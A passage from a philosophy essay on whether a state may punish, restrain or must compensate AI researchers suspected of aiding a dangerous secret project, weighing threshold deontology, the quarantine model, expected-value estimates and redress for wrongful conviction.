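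The table treats a small chance of extinction as equivalent to a certain loss of fewer lives, which a threshold deontologist need not accept. Threshold deontology permits violating someone's rights only when respecting them would mean disaster. If the overall risk is 10% and convicting five people reduces it to 9.9999%, the state isn't in that situation, because it faces almost the same danger either way.

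Officials could try to pass the threshold by adding up small risks. If 50,000 researchers each add a one-in-a-million risk, punishing all of them might save 400 million expected lives, far above either threshold in the table. But the number of innocent people punished would also rise, and the state would still save about 8,000 expected lives for each person it imprisoned. If that does not justify imprisoning one innocent person, it is hard to see why the same ratio would justify imprisoning thousands.

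Accepting a threshold does not commit anyone to using criminal punishment to reach it. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* makes this point in response to Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, who argued that governments may be obliged to execute murderers if that deters enough murders. It argues that a government that imposes an unjustified punishment commits an injustice distinct from failing to prevent private murders. Similarly, failing to prevent an AI catastrophe would be terrible, but not the same wrong as convicting Brandt. If the aim is only to stop the author, the state can restrain the suspects without calling anyone a criminal.

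### Restraint without blame

A state may quarantine someone who has been exposed to Ebola, even though they have done nothing wrong. The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso would treat dangerous offenders similarly. They doubt that anyone has the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment, but think a state may restrain people to protect others. Under their *quarantine model*, the state must use the least restrictive method that works, keep people in decent conditions and release them when they are no longer dangerous. Someone who believes in free will and blame can still use the model for people whose guilt the state can't prove.

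The model has a troubling precedent. In 1907 New York confined Mary Mallon, a healthy cook who carried typhoid. It released her in 1910 on condition that she stop cooking, but the laundry work she found paid less. She went back to cooking under a false name, started an outbreak at a maternity hospital and spent the remaining 23 years of her life in quarantine. If the city had compensated her properly for losing her profession, she might have obeyed the ban, and the people she later infected might have stayed well.

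Suppose the state bars Brandt and the other four from AI research for ten years, pays their full salaries, and says publicly that it isn't accusing any of them. This treats Brandt much better than a prison sentence would, but it's still hard to justify as a quarantine.

Health officials usually quarantine people exposed to Ebola for 21 days, because anyone infected will show symptoms by then. A ten-year research ban lasts more than 170 times as long, and no test can show that a researcher has stopped being dangerous. The reason for the ban might also disappear much sooner, for instance if the banned method became obsolete. The state would have to review the ban every few months and lift it as soon as the reason was gone.

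A work ban is also poorly suited to the danger. The author was helping the secret project by sending messages, and could keep sending them while banned. The ban would keep the author from learning newer methods, but not from passing on what they already know. Monitoring the five suspects' communications for three months, with a judge's permission, would protect people better and might identify the author. During that time, the state could suspend all five on full pay. If the investigation failed, the state would need new evidence to keep any of them out of the field.

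The philosopher Saul Smilansky objects that a fair quarantine would have to be so comfortable that it would no longer deter crime. If five people are paid to stay at home and one of them is the author, the state is paying a criminal, though it could reclaim the money if a court later convicted the author. The more serious worry is that officials who can't prove their case will call a punishment a quarantine. Full pay makes this more expensive, and independent reviews make it harder to hide.

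Four innocent people would still give up part of their careers for everyone else. Victor Tadros, who thinks people can have a duty to bear some losses for others, might say that Brandt has such a duty. But Tomlin (2017) argues in *Innocence Lost* that in extreme circumstances, Tadros's theory of punishment, which is based on such duties, cannot distinguish punishing the guilty from punishing the innocent. If extinction is at stake, Brandt might have a duty to accept the same loss as the author. Even so, Brandt, unlike the author, would deserve no blame and should be compensated.

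### What the state owes afterwards

Suppose a court convicts Brandt in an ordinary trial, and new evidence clears her after six years in prison. Nobody acted in bad faith. On Dworkin's account she has still suffered a moral harm, so the state can't claim it owes her nothing just because it followed the rules.

The state told everyone that she was a criminal, so it should publicly say that she was not, while that can still help her. The American government took 68 years to correct its decision against Robert Oppenheimer. The state should also pay her for the salary she lost and for the six years themselves, without requiring her to prove her innocence a second time. AI research will have changed so much that returning her licence may be useless unless she also gets training and a post in which to catch up. The state cannot repair some losses, such as years with a child, but it should still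 pay in full for the rest.

The state owes an innocent researcher more if it chose to take a greater risk of harming her. If it lowered the standard of proof, it knew it would convict more innocent people, so it should pay an independent body to review old cases and find them. If officials framed her, they should face prosecution. If the state restrained her without claiming she had done anything wrong, her compensation should start on the first day, because her claim does not depend on the state having made a mistake.

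The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think a person harmed as the lesser evil may resist by force because she keeps her rights, though others disagree. An innocent prisoner's use of force against a guard who believes she is guilty is hard to justify. But she surely does nothing wrong by insisting on her innocence, and a parole board should not keep her in prison longer because she refuses to confess.

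Compensation also tests whether officials believe their own estimates. Paying five researchers £200,000 a year each for ten years would cost £10 million. If restraining them saved 8,000 expected lives, that would be £1,250 per life, far less than the roughly £2 million that British transport planners will spend to prevent one death. If the author's marginal risk were only one in a trillion, the cost would be £1.25 billion per life. A minister who says the danger justifies taking ten years of Brandt's career, but not paying for them, probably doesn't believe the estimate of 8,000 lives.
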